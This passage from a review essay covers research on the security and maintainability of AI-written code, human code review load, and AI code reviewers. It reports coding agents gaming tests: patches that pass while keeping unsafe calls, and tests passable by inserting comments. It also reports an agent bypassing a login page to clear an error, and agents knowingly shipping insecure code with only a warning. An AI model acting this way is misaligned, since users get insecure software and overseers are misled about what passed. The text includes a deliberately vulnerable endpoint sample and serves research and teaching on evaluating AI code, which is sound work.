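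Adopting projects added far more code at first, but the gain disappeared after two months. The changes in the quality measures lasted longer. Static analyser warnings rose by 30.3% relative to the comparison projects, and total cognitive complexity rose by 41.6%. Duplication rose by an estimated 7%, which was not statistically significant.

Much of the increase seems to come from having more code. In a separate analysis that followed changes in project size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity was about 9%. This is compatible with Larsen and Moghaddam's finding on architectural smells, because complexity can grow inside functions without affecting the links between components.

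He, Miller and colleagues also tested whether complexity slows later work. On their logarithmic scale, the coefficient linking complexity to lines added the next month is −0.718. Doubling a project's complexity would therefore reduce the lines added by 1 − 2^(−0.718), or about 39%. The paper gives 64.5%, which is the result of leaving out the minus sign in the exponent.

Even the correct estimate doesn't explain the lost speed, because by the same model, complexity would have to roughly quadruple to cancel the boost from Cursor. Many developers may have stopped using Cursor. In months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings, the projects kept adding more code than expected.

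The study looked at whole projects in ordinary use. Most of the adoptions took place between August 2024 and March 2025, so its findings may not apply to current agents. Its measure of speed is also a poor guide to maintenance effort. A month spent replacing five copies of a function with one may add very few lines, even though it makes the next change easier.

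## Security holes in code that works

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets people do things they aren't allowed to do. It can cause harm as soon as the code goes online, whereas poor maintainability slows a team down later.

Functional tests give little evidence about vulnerabilities because they try examples of intended use. The following endpoint, which is the part of a web service that answers one kind of request, returns an invoice:

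```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:invoice_id>")
@login_required
def show_invoice(invoice_id):
    return find_invoice(invoice_id).to_json()
```

A typical test logs in as Alice, requests one of her invoices and checks the result. The code passes but never compares the invoice's owner with the person requesting it, so any customer with an account can read everyone's invoices. Searching only the current user's invoices fixes the flaw.

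The test covers one chosen request, while the security requirement covers every user and everything they might send:

for all users u and invoices i: if u may not see i, no request from u reveals i

A tester can log in as Bob and confirm that the service refuses to show Alice's invoice, but that test covers only one endpoint.

Tests can miss a hole even when the agent's task is to close it. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, describe an agent repairing code that built a system command from outside input. It added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the unsafe call. The tests used only harmless inputs, so the patch passed. Bai and colleagues confirmed 170 such failures in 1,030 runs, though all the runs used GPT-4o-mini, now an old model.

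### Exploits as oracles

Static analysers flag patterns that may be harmless in one program and dangerous in another. An exploit-based oracle instead runs the program, attempts the forbidden action and checks whether it succeeds.

*BaxBench* (2025), an early benchmark of this kind, has 392 tasks in which a model writes the server side of a web application. The grader first checks that the application works and then runs exploits against it. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, wrote correct programs for 60% of the tasks. On average, exploits succeeded against more than half of each model's correct programs.

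A successful exploit demonstrates a security hole, but a failed one shows only that this attempt didn't work. An exploit may even fail because the program does nothing at all, so benchmarks usually count code as secure only if it also passes the functional tests.

The exploit also has to test behaviour. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed an existing collection of security tests and found that many searched the source text, so a solution could sometimes pass by including certain comments. They replaced these with tests that replay a known attack on the running program. As a control, they pasted the lines of the real fix into the vulnerable code as comments and confirmed that the code still failed the new tests.

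Security tests can also be too strict if they accept only the defence that the original developers chose. *AuraForge* (2026) describes a way to reduce this risk. One AI agent reads the public records about a vulnerability and writes down the property that secure code must have, without specifying a particular defence. Another agent then writes tests for that property, and uses the real fix only to check that the tests fail before it is applied and pass afterwards.

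### SusVibes

Vibe coding means describing software in ordinary language and accepting an agent's code with little review. SusVibes, a benchmark from December 2025, measures the security of the code agents write when they add features to existing projects. Zhao, Wang and colleagues built it from real vulnerabilities that developers had later fixed (*Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, 2026).

For each vulnerability, an AI agent deletes the feature that contained the hole from the pre-fix version of the project. Another agent writes a request for that feature without mentioning security, and the agent under test has to implement the feature. The functional tests come from the vulnerable version and the security tests from the developers' fix. A task is valid only if the vulnerable code passes the functional tests but fails the security tests, and the fixed code passes both.

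Five software engineers then checked whether the security tests would accept other secure solutions. They found that 6.5% of the tests depended on details of the original fix, and another 44% might reject some unusual but secure solutions. After they revised the tests, 186 of the 200 tasks remained.

SWE-agent running on Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code for 57.0% of the tasks, the highest rate in the study. Its code was both working and secure for only 11.8%, which gives:

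P(secure | works) = 11.8 / 57.0 ≈ 21%

No combination of model and agent software scored above 12.9% on the joint measure, even though the instructions included a general reminder about security. Telling the agent which type of weakness to avoid raised Claude 4 Sonnet's joint score to 15.1%, but the share of tasks with working code fell to 55.4%.

In one task, the agent had to write code that restores a visitor's login session from stored data. Its version read the session's creation time and maximum age but never compared them, so sessions never expired. A test that logs in and immediately loads a page would still pass.

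Every task in the benchmark involves a feature that a human developer first implemented insecurely, so these figures don't show how often agents write insecure code in general. They also can't show whether agents are more or less careful than people, because the first human versions would all score zero for security.

When Kadam re-tested current frontier agents on SusVibes for an October 2026 review, the agents still wrote working but insecure code on 38 to 44 percent of tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet had done so on 45 percent in the original study.

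The gap between how often agents write working code and how often that code is also secure can stay about the same even as agents improve at security. Suppose one agent writes working code for 60% of tasks, and code that is both working and secure for 20%. Two thirds of its working code is insecure. If a better agent scores 90% and 50%, the gap is still 40 points, but only 44% of its working code is insecure. In Kadam's re-test, models that were better at general programming also wrote secure code more often.

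### The protections that agents leave out

Wu and colleagues' benchmark has 450 tasks based on 150 known vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. For each vulnerability, the agent writes a function in one task, a file in another and a larger part of the project in the third. Six frontier agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but even the agent with the best security results, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. Most of the vulnerabilities come from a pool in which Wu and colleagues favoured the hardest cases, so agents would probably do better on ordinary requests.

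The agents did best on memory safety, where 34.3% of attempts were both working and secure. A typical protection is to check that a position lies inside an array before reading from it, which a careful programmer does anyway. The agents did worst when the code had to withhold certain information, where only 0.7% of attempts were both working and secure. Secure code there depends on a policy about who may see what, and the task description didn't state one.

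Some of these failures are partly due to incomplete requests. An agent may be able to infer a sensible policy from the rest of the project, but it can't know every rule the owners have in mind. Wu and colleagues had switched off the tools that would have let the agents ask a person.

The agents could often write the missing protection when prompted. One added sentence asking for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's joint score from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models gained about 16 points each, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one. The reminder barely helped with withholding information, probably because a general request for security doesn't supply the missing policy.

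Existing code may also lead agents to write insecure code. Every model's joint score was at least as high when rewriting a large part of a project as when filling in a single function, although the larger job was harder to get working. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a missing function makes an agent more likely to reproduce the original, vulnerable design. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) raises the related concern that each hole in a project could become a template for new ones.

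### Vibe-coded applications on the public internet

Benchmarks use tasks known to be risky. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) instead examined 200 publicly accessible web applications that agents had written almost entirely. They found at least one vulnerability in 182 of the applications (91.0%) and 1,186 in total, about two thirds of which they rated high or critical in severity. Missing or incomplete permission checks, like the one in the invoice example, affected 64% of the applications.

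Two AI agents, each with two sets of security instructions, audited every application and produced 11,150 reports. The researchers merged duplicates and dropped holes that people had introduced, leaving 2,125. Another agent discarded those with no workable route to the flaw, leaving 1,287. Two of the researchers then had to agree that each remaining hole was exploitable. Two outside researchers also audited 20 applications without seeing these results and found nothing new.

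How far the 91% applies depends on how Deng and colleagues chose the applications:

| Selection step | Projects remaining |
|---|---|
| GitHub projects with traces of Claude Code or Lovable, two AI coding tools | 74,800 |
| Documented applications within set limits on size and history | 38,078 |
| First change marked as AI-written, and at least 90% of all changes and lines | 9,041 |
| Web applications | 8,695 |
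| Applications that are reachable online | 984 |
| Random sample | 200 |

Because the last step was random, the figure should hold for the 984 applications to within about five points. It is much less certain for other software. The 90% rule excludes projects in which a programmer rewrote much of the agent's code, and those may be the ones people checked most carefully. The sample also leaves out private company software and projects whose owners removed the AI markers.

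Deng and colleagues also didn't audit a matching set of human-written applications, so their study can't show that agents write less secure applications than people would with the same time and experience. They did find that many applications of this kind went online with serious holes.

Deng and colleagues identified three classes of cause from the code and history behind each vulnerability. They attribute 752 vulnerabilities (63.4%) to knowledge defects, mostly cases where nobody requested a protection and the agent didn't add one. Another 274 (23.1%) are objective defects, where getting a feature to work took priority over security. In one application, the agent added a way around the login page to get past an authentication error. The remaining 160 (13.5%) are memory defects, where a security requirement was lost or not applied everywhere. For example, an agent added an access check for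 new endpoints but left 11 older ones unprotected.

These labels depend on what evidence survives. A comment saying that password verification will be added later shows that somebody postponed it. A missing check without a comment looks the same whether the agent never considered it or considered it and left it out, so the share of knowledge defects may be overestimated.

Deng and colleagues also recreated the circumstances behind 70 of the vulnerabilities and had agents repeat the original tasks three times under each of eight conditions. The same vulnerability returned in 434 of 1,680 runs (25.8%). Telling the agents that the code should be ready for production reduced the rate from 25.7% to 11.0%. A more detailed technical request raised the rate to 45.7%, possibly because the agents followed the instructions more literally.

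In 90 of the 434 vulnerable runs (20.7%), the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk in its log but delivered the insecure code anyway, often adding a warning or comment instead of a fix. Somebody reading the logs could have caught those cases. Deng and colleagues give this count only for vulnerable runs, so it doesn't show how often an agent noticed a risk and dealt with it.

### Training agents to look for unstated requirements

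Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureVibe*, tried to improve this behaviour through training. They first compared GPT-5.6 Sol with Qwen 3.5 35B, a smaller and less secure model, on SusVibes tasks for which both had written working code. Qwen was less than half as likely to plan and test for the hidden security requirement.

General attention to security didn't seem to be enough. Among GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions, testing for the relevant weakness correlated positively with passing the security tests (0.20), while security testing of any kind correlated negatively (−0.19). Agents may do more general security testing on harder tasks, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that such testing does harm.

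The training recipe starts with examples for the smaller model to imitate. A larger model, MiniMax M2.7, made 20 attempts for each training case, and Wang and colleagues kept only the successes:

| Type of example | What the larger model received | Condition for keeping the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | A feature request and a general security reminder | The code passes the functional and security tests |
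| Coding with guidance | The request and details of the weakness to avoid | The code passes the functional and security tests |
| Planning | The request and a list of possible weaknesses | The model identifies the right weakness |
| Testing | The request and details of the weakness | The new test distinguishes the vulnerable code from the secure code |

This produced 1,648 examples, including 95 of planning and 110 of testing. A similar number of examples without planning or testing produced a less secure model on both validation benchmarks, so the variety seems to improve security.

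The model then practises on its own. It makes several attempts at each task and receives a reward of 1 for code that works and is secure, 0.5 for code that works but has the hole, and a negative reward for code that doesn't work. Training favours attempts that do better than the others in their group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If every attempt works but contains the hole, they all earn 0.5. The standard deviation of the rewards is zero, so the system discards the group. The model therefore can't learn from these rewards to close a hole that it never closes by chance.

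For such cases, Wang and colleagues use hints instead. A copy of the model acts as a teacher and receives detailed guidance about the weakness, while the student attempts the task without that guidance. Training moves the student's prediction at each token closer to the teacher's, so the student can learn even when all its attempts fail. The guidance has to be specific, because naming only the category of weakness barely improved the teacher's code.

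The trained models improved on benchmarks they hadn't practised on. Practice with rewards alone produced the best joint score on BaxBench, a rise of 6.9 points. Hints worked better on SusVibes. On its 78 tasks with types of weakness absent from the training data, the number with secure, working code rose from 6 to 15. The number with working code, secure or not, rose from 16 to 30, so the share of working solutions that were secure rose from about 38% to 50%.

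Results were weaker on PatchEval-Gen, a validation benchmark that also involves adding features to existing projects. The best version gained two points on the joint measure, and some versions did worse than the untrained model. The data description also suggests that the later training stages used the same tasks as the validation sets. The gains on SusVibes and BaxBench are therefore better evidence that the training works.

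Security training did not make the model worse at ordinary programming. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60.9% to between 63.4% and 65.0%, depending on the version. Wang and colleagues credit the planning and testing examples, but imitating a larger model's successful work could have produced the same gain.

### When security tests miss other holes

A security test usually looks for one kind of hole. SusVibes has an average of 3.5 security tests per task, and about 92% of its tasks target a single type of weakness. A patch that avoids the original vulnerability but introduces a different one can still count as secure, and in SecureVibe's training it would earn the full reward. The applications that Deng and colleagues audited had an average of about six vulnerabilities each, which suggests how much a test for one hole could miss.

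Deng and colleagues recommend turning recurring requirements, such as permission checks on the server, into rules that the agent's software enforces. For example, a program could list every endpoint and confirm that each one rejects visitors who haven't logged in, unless the team has marked it as public. This would catch an unprotected endpoint that nobody had thought to test, but it would miss the flaw in the invoice endpoint, which does require a login. To catch that flaw, somebody has to specify which customers may see which invoices.

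## What human reviewers catch

A person reading the invoice endpoint could notice that it never checks who owns the invoice, even if no test covers that. On platforms such as GitHub, a reviewer sees a description of the change and a diff, which shows the lines the author added or removed with a little of the surrounding code. The reviewer has to look up the rest of the project separately.

Suppose a code change is described as "Add invoice page". The diff contains little of what the reviewer needs to know. They need to know what the page is for, because one meant only for accounting staff may rightly show every invoice. They also need to read `find_invoice`, which is in another file and might already restrict the search to the current user. Then they need to consider the consequences, such as whether customers could see other people's invoices by changing the number in the address.

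For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird observed and interviewed developers at Microsoft and surveyed 873 programmers. The reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change. In the survey, 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that people who know the files give different feedback, which tends to be deeper and to catch subtler defects. When the description wasn't enough, reviewers ran the code, sent emails or went to talk to the author. Talking to the author is less useful if an agent wrote the code and the person who submitted it doesn't know why it works the way it does.

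### Mostly structure and clarity

Reviewers mainly find the kinds of problems that tests miss. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) classified the findings from nine reviews at a software company and 23 by groups of students. The programmers had already tested their code. Excluding false alarms, 77% of the company's findings and 85% of the students' concerned how easy the code was to understand or change, not what it did. At the company, just over half of these were structural, such as misplaced functionality or unused code. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* reports a similar 75:25 split between maintainability and functional fixes across more than 1,400 changes in two projects.

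Structural problems can make software slower to change. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite two experiments with pairs of programs that behaved identically. Changes to the less well-structured version took 28% to 36% longer.

Reviewers expect to find more bugs than they do. At Microsoft, 44% of the programmers who ranked their reasons for reviewing code put finding defects first. But when Bacchelli and Bird classified 570 review comments, only 14% were about defects. Most of those were about small logic errors, such as a wrong condition, and five were about security. Another 29% suggested improvements to the code. The programmers also said that finding defects requires more understanding of a change than any other goal of review, which may explain why reviewers comment on easier things.

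None of these percentages is a detection rate. If testing has already removed most of the bugs, even a perfect reviewer will report few. To measure detection, researchers have to know beforehand where the flaws are.

*First Come First Served* (2022) tested how attention affects detection by having 106 people review a change with defects planted in two files, shown in different orders. The order made no difference for one defect, but the odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last. If half the reviewers would find that defect when its file came first, about 26% would find it when the file came last. In 219,476 real pull requests, earlier files also received more comments.

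### How people review AI-written changes

Developers often say they check AI-written code more carefully. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested this by tracking the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw it without.

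Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% on a complex 25-line passage. Many believed they had been more thorough, but their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length, and a more detailed, line-by-line reading would have produced shorter ones. Each label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it to check or understand the code, which may account for some of the extra time. The experiment didn't measure how many flaws participants found, so it's unclear whether the extra time helped.

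In ordinary work, reviewers also have to cope with the number of changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to use AI to double its merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. Total pull requests had roughly tripled since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer handled about twice as many.

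| Share of pull requests | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Among pull requests that a person reviewed, the share with a written comment fell from about 44% to 31%. A reviewer can read carefully and approve without commenting, but reviewers with twice the work probably weren't reading everything as closely as before.

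The AI-written changes were larger, with a median of 66 lines versus 41 for other changes. After adjusting for size, they took about 20% longer to merge once a person had started reviewing them. They also received about 9% more human comments and were no less likely to get a human review. The number of review rounds did not differ. By contrast, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers in 300 open-source projects exchanged 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code.

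The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise at the company. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against hidden problems. A team is unlikely to revert a patch for duplicating a function or for having a security hole that nobody has found.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found a similar decline in leading open-source AI projects, where output rose while human review comments per line of code fell. It also quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) covers an industry survey that found the main bottleneck has moved to debugging, understanding and maintaining code. Coleman Parkes conducted the survey for Undo, which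 sells tools for tracing the causes of bugs.

### Losing track of the codebase

Developers usually learn how a program works by writing it, and may learn less when an agent writes it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 35 students, academic staff and developers worked with code they had written themselves and code they had generated by prompting a model. On average, they completed comprehension tasks 20% faster on their own code and found 11% more of the faults the researchers had planted. Comprehension was significantly worse among participants who relied heavily on the model and were less engaged in the task.

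*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) shows how good output can hide this loss. Participants who built websites with coding agents later did better at extending them without an agent. But they had also started from more successful websites, and adjusting for that reversed the advantage. Participants understood their code better when the agent had written simpler code.

Bodkin and colleagues summarise randomised experiments in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. AI use impaired their ability to read and debug code, and on average it didn't make them significantly faster.

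If familiarity with the code lets reviewers find subtle defects, a team that has agents write most of its code may gradually lose the people best able to review it. These experiments make that plausible, but they didn't test it on teams over time.

### Choosing what to read

When a team can't read everything closely, the benefit of review depends on which changes people read. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 100 changes pass every automated check and 30 of them have a hidden flaw. The team has time to read 20 closely, and a close reading finds a flaw 70% of the time if there is one. The expected number found is:

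flaws found = changes read × share with flaws × detection rate

| How the team chooses 20 changes | Flawed changes it reads | Flaws it finds | Flaws left among all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6 | 4.2 | 25.8 |
| With a ranking that doubles the flaw rate | 12 | 8.4 | 21.6 |
| With a perfect ranking | 20 | 14 | 16 |

A ranking that doubles the flaw rate among the changes reviewers read also doubles the number of flaws they find for the same effort, but most of the flaws remain. Even with a perfect ranking, the team has no time to read ten of the flawed changes and misses the flaws in six of the ones it reads.

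If agents then produce 200 changes with the same flaw rate, a team that reads 20 at random still finds 4.2 flaws, but 55.8 remain. Reading 40 changes in the same time helps only if the team still catches more than 35% of the flaws in them.

The calculation counts every flaw equally, but a team might sensibly read a change to its payment system before a change to an internal report, even if the change to the report is more likely to have a flaw. The calculation also assumes that reviewers agree on what a flaw is, although METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches their own projects had merged.

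### The argument that reviewing AI code cannot work

*Reviewing AI Code Is Not A Viable Argument* (Depierre, 2026) bases its case on the limits of human attention. It cites research showing that reviewers become much less effective after about an hour, and that few reviews are effective at more than 400 lines an hour. Depierre guesses that most people could manage two one-hour sessions a day, which would limit a developer to about 800 lines of properly reviewed code a day, including tests and configuration, however quickly an agent can write. Depierre also mentions tentative evidence that people reviewing AI-written code find fewer defects but feel more confident that they have found them all.

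In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) takes a view of human reviewers similar to Depierre's. But while Depierre doubts that coding assistants can help people write code better or faster, Monperrus would keep the agents and stop requiring a person to review every change. Monperrus argues that people approve AI-written code because it looks right and passes the tests, and because checking it properly takes too much effort. Monperrus would therefore have other agents do the routine reviewing and leave people to approve high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which somebody is legally accountable.

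The growing load at the company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied supports the claim that people can't closely review everything agents produce, but human review can still be useful. In the illustration, a team that reads a well-chosen fifth of the changes removes more than a quarter of the flaws. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, cite earlier research in which greater participation in reviews was associated with fewer defects after release. They also find that even the best AI reviewer they tested misses about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers caught.

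It is also unclear how well the older findings about attention apply to AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled and field studies of fatigue, overreliance and misplaced confidence among people who review such code. An AI critic may not solve the attention problem. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professionals who started from an automated review found more minor issues, but they did not find more of the serious ones or save time.

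### Smaller changes and earlier plans

One common response is to have agents submit smaller changes. Yang and colleagues cite large studies in which review comments on larger changes were less often useful. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes an analysis in which larger changes were less likely to be merged, whichever agent wrote them. These are correlations, and large changes may simply involve harder work. In a controlled experiment, professionals and graduate students reported fewer false problems when a mixed change was split into its separate parts, but they didn't find more defects. Splitting a change also leaves the same number of lines to read.

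Reviewers can also check the agent's plan before it writes any code. If the plan for fixing Django's duplicate menu entries were to add `distinct()` to the query, a maintainer who knew about point columns could reject it in seconds. A reviewer who didn't know about them would probably approve the plan, just as they would the patch. Reviewing plans saves reading and rework, but it still depends on somebody knowing the project.

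Developers who work this way often like it. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes one who finds reviewing "a whole lot less taxing" after telling the agent exactly how to build something, but this is one developer's account and doesn't measure how many flaws reviewers find. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) calls the effect of plan files on outcomes the most pressing open question. The plans it examined mostly listed implementation steps, the files involved and how to test the result. None clarified requirements or explored alternative designs, where an early human opinion might help most.

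Older evidence on reviewing designs first is also inconclusive. The company that Mäntylä and Lassenius studied held design reviews before coding, but its code reviewers still found design problems. Nobody had recorded how many problems the design reviews had prevented.

### Reading by risk and holding someone responsible

Yang and colleagues recommend matching review effort to the complexity of the change. The arithmetic supports selective reading if the ranking of changes works, but a useful ranking may be hard to build. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026), the information available when a pull request was opened only modestly explained how many comments it would receive or how long it would take to merge. This is only indirect evidence, because neither outcome measures hidden flaws.

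Complex changes may also be harder to review well. If the ranking in the illustration doubles the flaw rate but detection drops from 70% to 50% on the changes it selects, reviewers find 6 flaws instead of 8.4. A team could test its ranking by also reading a few changes chosen at random. If those have flaws just as often, the ranking isn't helping.

Some experimental evidence supports making a named person responsible. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Mosier and colleagues, which found that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. That study long predates coding agents, and a name on an approval doesn't guarantee careful reading. At the company where the review load doubled, the typical reviewer's silent approvals also roughly doubled.

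Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether the people responsible for AI-written work understand it. In what they call a comprehension audit, an independent auditor selects a piece of work and asks the team to explain it without help from AI. If nobody on the team can explain an important part, development of that work stops until somebody can. Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to make people study AI-written work more carefully. They support the proposal with evidence that review is declining, but report no trial of the audits.

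## How well AI models judge work that has no test

An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares work. Teams use one when no test can settle a question and people don't have time to read everything. AI tools now review most pull requests at the company where each reviewer's load doubled.

A judge can score a piece of work or give a verdict, such as "ready to merge". It can also pick the better of two pieces, though even the better one may not be good enough. Or it can write a critique, which lists problems for a person to look into. A wrong verdict can let a flawed patch into a project, while a mistaken comment in a critique wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, provided the reviewer checks it.

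### Reading the code and running it

The simplest judge is a single call to a language model. The prompt contains the task, the diff and perhaps a rubric, and the model returns a score or comments. When reviewing the invoice endpoint, this judge may notice that the diff never compares the invoice's owner with the current user. But it can't open the file containing `find_invoice`, so it has to guess whether that function does the check.

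An agent with access to the repository can open that file. It can also start the service, log in as Bob and request Alice's invoice, which shows directly whether the hole exists. This takes longer and costs more. On CRBugBench, Yang and colleagues' benchmark for AI code reviewers, Claude Opus 5 took almost ten minutes and $2.97 per review.

Across ten models, opening files and searching made up 75% of these agents' steps, and running code only 8%. But running code can expose bugs that reading misses. To check a change to the video downloader yt-dlp, Claude Opus 5 retrieved archived web pages and ran the new code on them. The code recovered a video's ID from only two of the nine livestream pages tested.

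### Accuracy when flaws are rare

Recall is the share of real flaws that a judge flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real flaws. Accuracy, the share of all its verdicts that are right, can hide poor precision. Suppose a judge flags 90% of flawed changes and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 changes, it would produce these results:

| Changes with a flaw | Real flaws flagged | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision |
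|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 270 | 70 | 90% | 79% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 90% | 50% |
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 90% | 16% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row, but when only 20 changes are flawed, reviewers get more than five false alarms for each real flaw. A judge that approved everything would be 98% accurate in that case and find nothing. If p is the share of changes with a flaw, r is recall and f is the share of sound changes that the judge wrongly flags, then:

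precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

If 2% of changes are flawed, the false alarm rate f would have to drop from 10% to about 1.8% for half the flags to be real. A judge for rare security holes therefore needs a much lower false alarm rate than one for common problems.

These measures require somebody to know which changes are flawed. Where nobody does, researchers compare the judge with experts, but the result means little unless they also report how often the experts agree with each other. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) had three developers label 60 AI reviews. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority label on 71.7% of them, while agreement between pairs of developers ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. A majority label is usually easier to match than one person's because it cancels out some individual mistakes, so the model may look as reliable as another developer without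 being so.

Simple agreement is also misleading when one label is much more common. If experts call 90% of comments useful, a judge that calls every comment useful will agree with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so a judge that calls everything useful gets a kappa of zero. Yang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 between their AI judges and people, but those judges had already been told about the bug and only had to decide whether a reviewer's comment described it, which is much easier than judging without the answer.

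### How many known bugs AI reviewers find

Pereira and colleagues took bugs from SWE-bench Verified and traced each one back to the pull request that introduced it. They gave 174 of these pull requests to AI reviewers. The best systems found about a third of the known bugs. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found only 8.1%, although AI judges rated 78.0% of its comments useful. A developer reading those comments could easily think it was a good reviewer.

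Results on CRBugBench are more encouraging. It has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects, split evenly between bugs that human reviewers caught before the merge and bugs that people found later. The agent isn't told that there is a bug, and it ranks its findings by severity. Claude Opus 5's top five findings included the known bug in 79.6% of the tasks with bugs caught before the merge and 64.2% of those with bugs found later. Its overall rate was 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier.

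Much of the difference between the two benchmarks' results probably comes from the models tested. Pereira and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and smaller models, including GPT-5 mini, which appears in both studies. GPT-5 mini found 33.7% of the bugs in CR-Bench-v2 when it revised its own review, and 33.4% of the bugs in CRBugBench that people found after the merge. The tasks differ, so the close match may be partly a coincidence, but a third is clearly out of date as an estimate of the share of bugs the best models find.

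*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI reviewers find problems that human reviewers raised. It turns each human comment into a test and checks whether a coding agent can pass it using the AI's review. In March 2026, the review agents, including Claude Code and Codex, identified about 40% of the problems. A low score doesn't necessarily mean a poor review, because an agent gets no credit for finding real problems that the human reviewers overlooked.

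CRBugBench comes mostly from researchers at Microsoft, which sells the Copilot software that ran the models. It also tested four models on 800 tasks from two private Microsoft code repositories, where performance was up to 25.5% lower than on the open-source projects. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. This difference accounts for about a fifth of the drop. The models may also have lacked background knowledge about the private code, which can't have been in their training data.

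### How many comments are wrong

An AI reviewer's false alarms are harder to count, because CRBugBench measures only recall. Claude Opus 5 made about six findings per review, and roughly one in eight findings was the known bug. The others could be different bugs, minor suggestions or mistakes.

Asking a model for more findings can give people more to read without surfacing many more bugs. On the bugs caught before merge, a prompt asking for a comprehensive review raised Claude Opus 5's output from 5.8 findings per review to 9.3, but the share of bugs in its top five findings rose by only 0.3 points. GPT-5.6 Sol, which normally makes fewer than three findings on these tasks, gained 5.6 points from the same prompt with about one extra finding per review.

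Pereira and colleagues' usefulness rating is the closest thing to a measure of precision. By that rating, 22% of Gemini Code Assist's comments neither identified the bug nor made a valid suggestion. But the rating depends heavily on the judge. All nine systems got their highest usefulness scores from GPT-5.4 and their lowest from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The judges agreed more on which system was better, so a team can trust a single judge more for comparing two reviewers than for estimating how many comments are wrong.

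Yang and colleagues also cite an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests from 2025. Developers acted on many of the automated comments but complained that some were faulty or irrelevant. Pull requests also took longer to close on average.

### Flaws that AI reviewers miss

When agents miss a bug, they have usually opened the file that contains it. In CRBugBench, agents opened that file in 95.6% of runs, commented on it in 80.2%, and identified the bug in 56.2%.

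Agents' odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high if the bug was visible in the diff, after adjusting for other differences between the tasks. Bugs were harder to find if spotting them required checking other files, knowing the project or running the program. Agents also did worse on large changes, changes that mixed several kinds of work, and pull requests that fixed bugs. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent reviewing a fix may concentrate on whether the fix works and pay less attention to whether it breaks anything else.

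Agents were better at finding serious bugs than minor ones, and worse at finding usability problems. Compared with agents, people were relatively better at catching maintainability problems and worse at catching severe bugs and reliability problems.

The maintainability result needs some caution because of how the benchmark collects bugs. It includes a problem only if a reviewer pointed it out or somebody later reported and fixed it. Few people file bug reports about confusing functions, so reviewers may have already caught most of the maintainability problems in the data. That would make human reviewers look good at finding these problems even if they miss many more.

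The finding that people and Claude Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs is also weak evidence of how a real team would perform. By construction, people caught all of the first half of the bugs and none of the second. The agent does add something by catching 64.2% of the second half, which brings the total to (100 + 64.2) / 2, or 82.1%.

### Choosing between research proposals

Code reviewers can be graded against known bugs, but for research proposals the closest substitute is usually an expert's opinion. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers.

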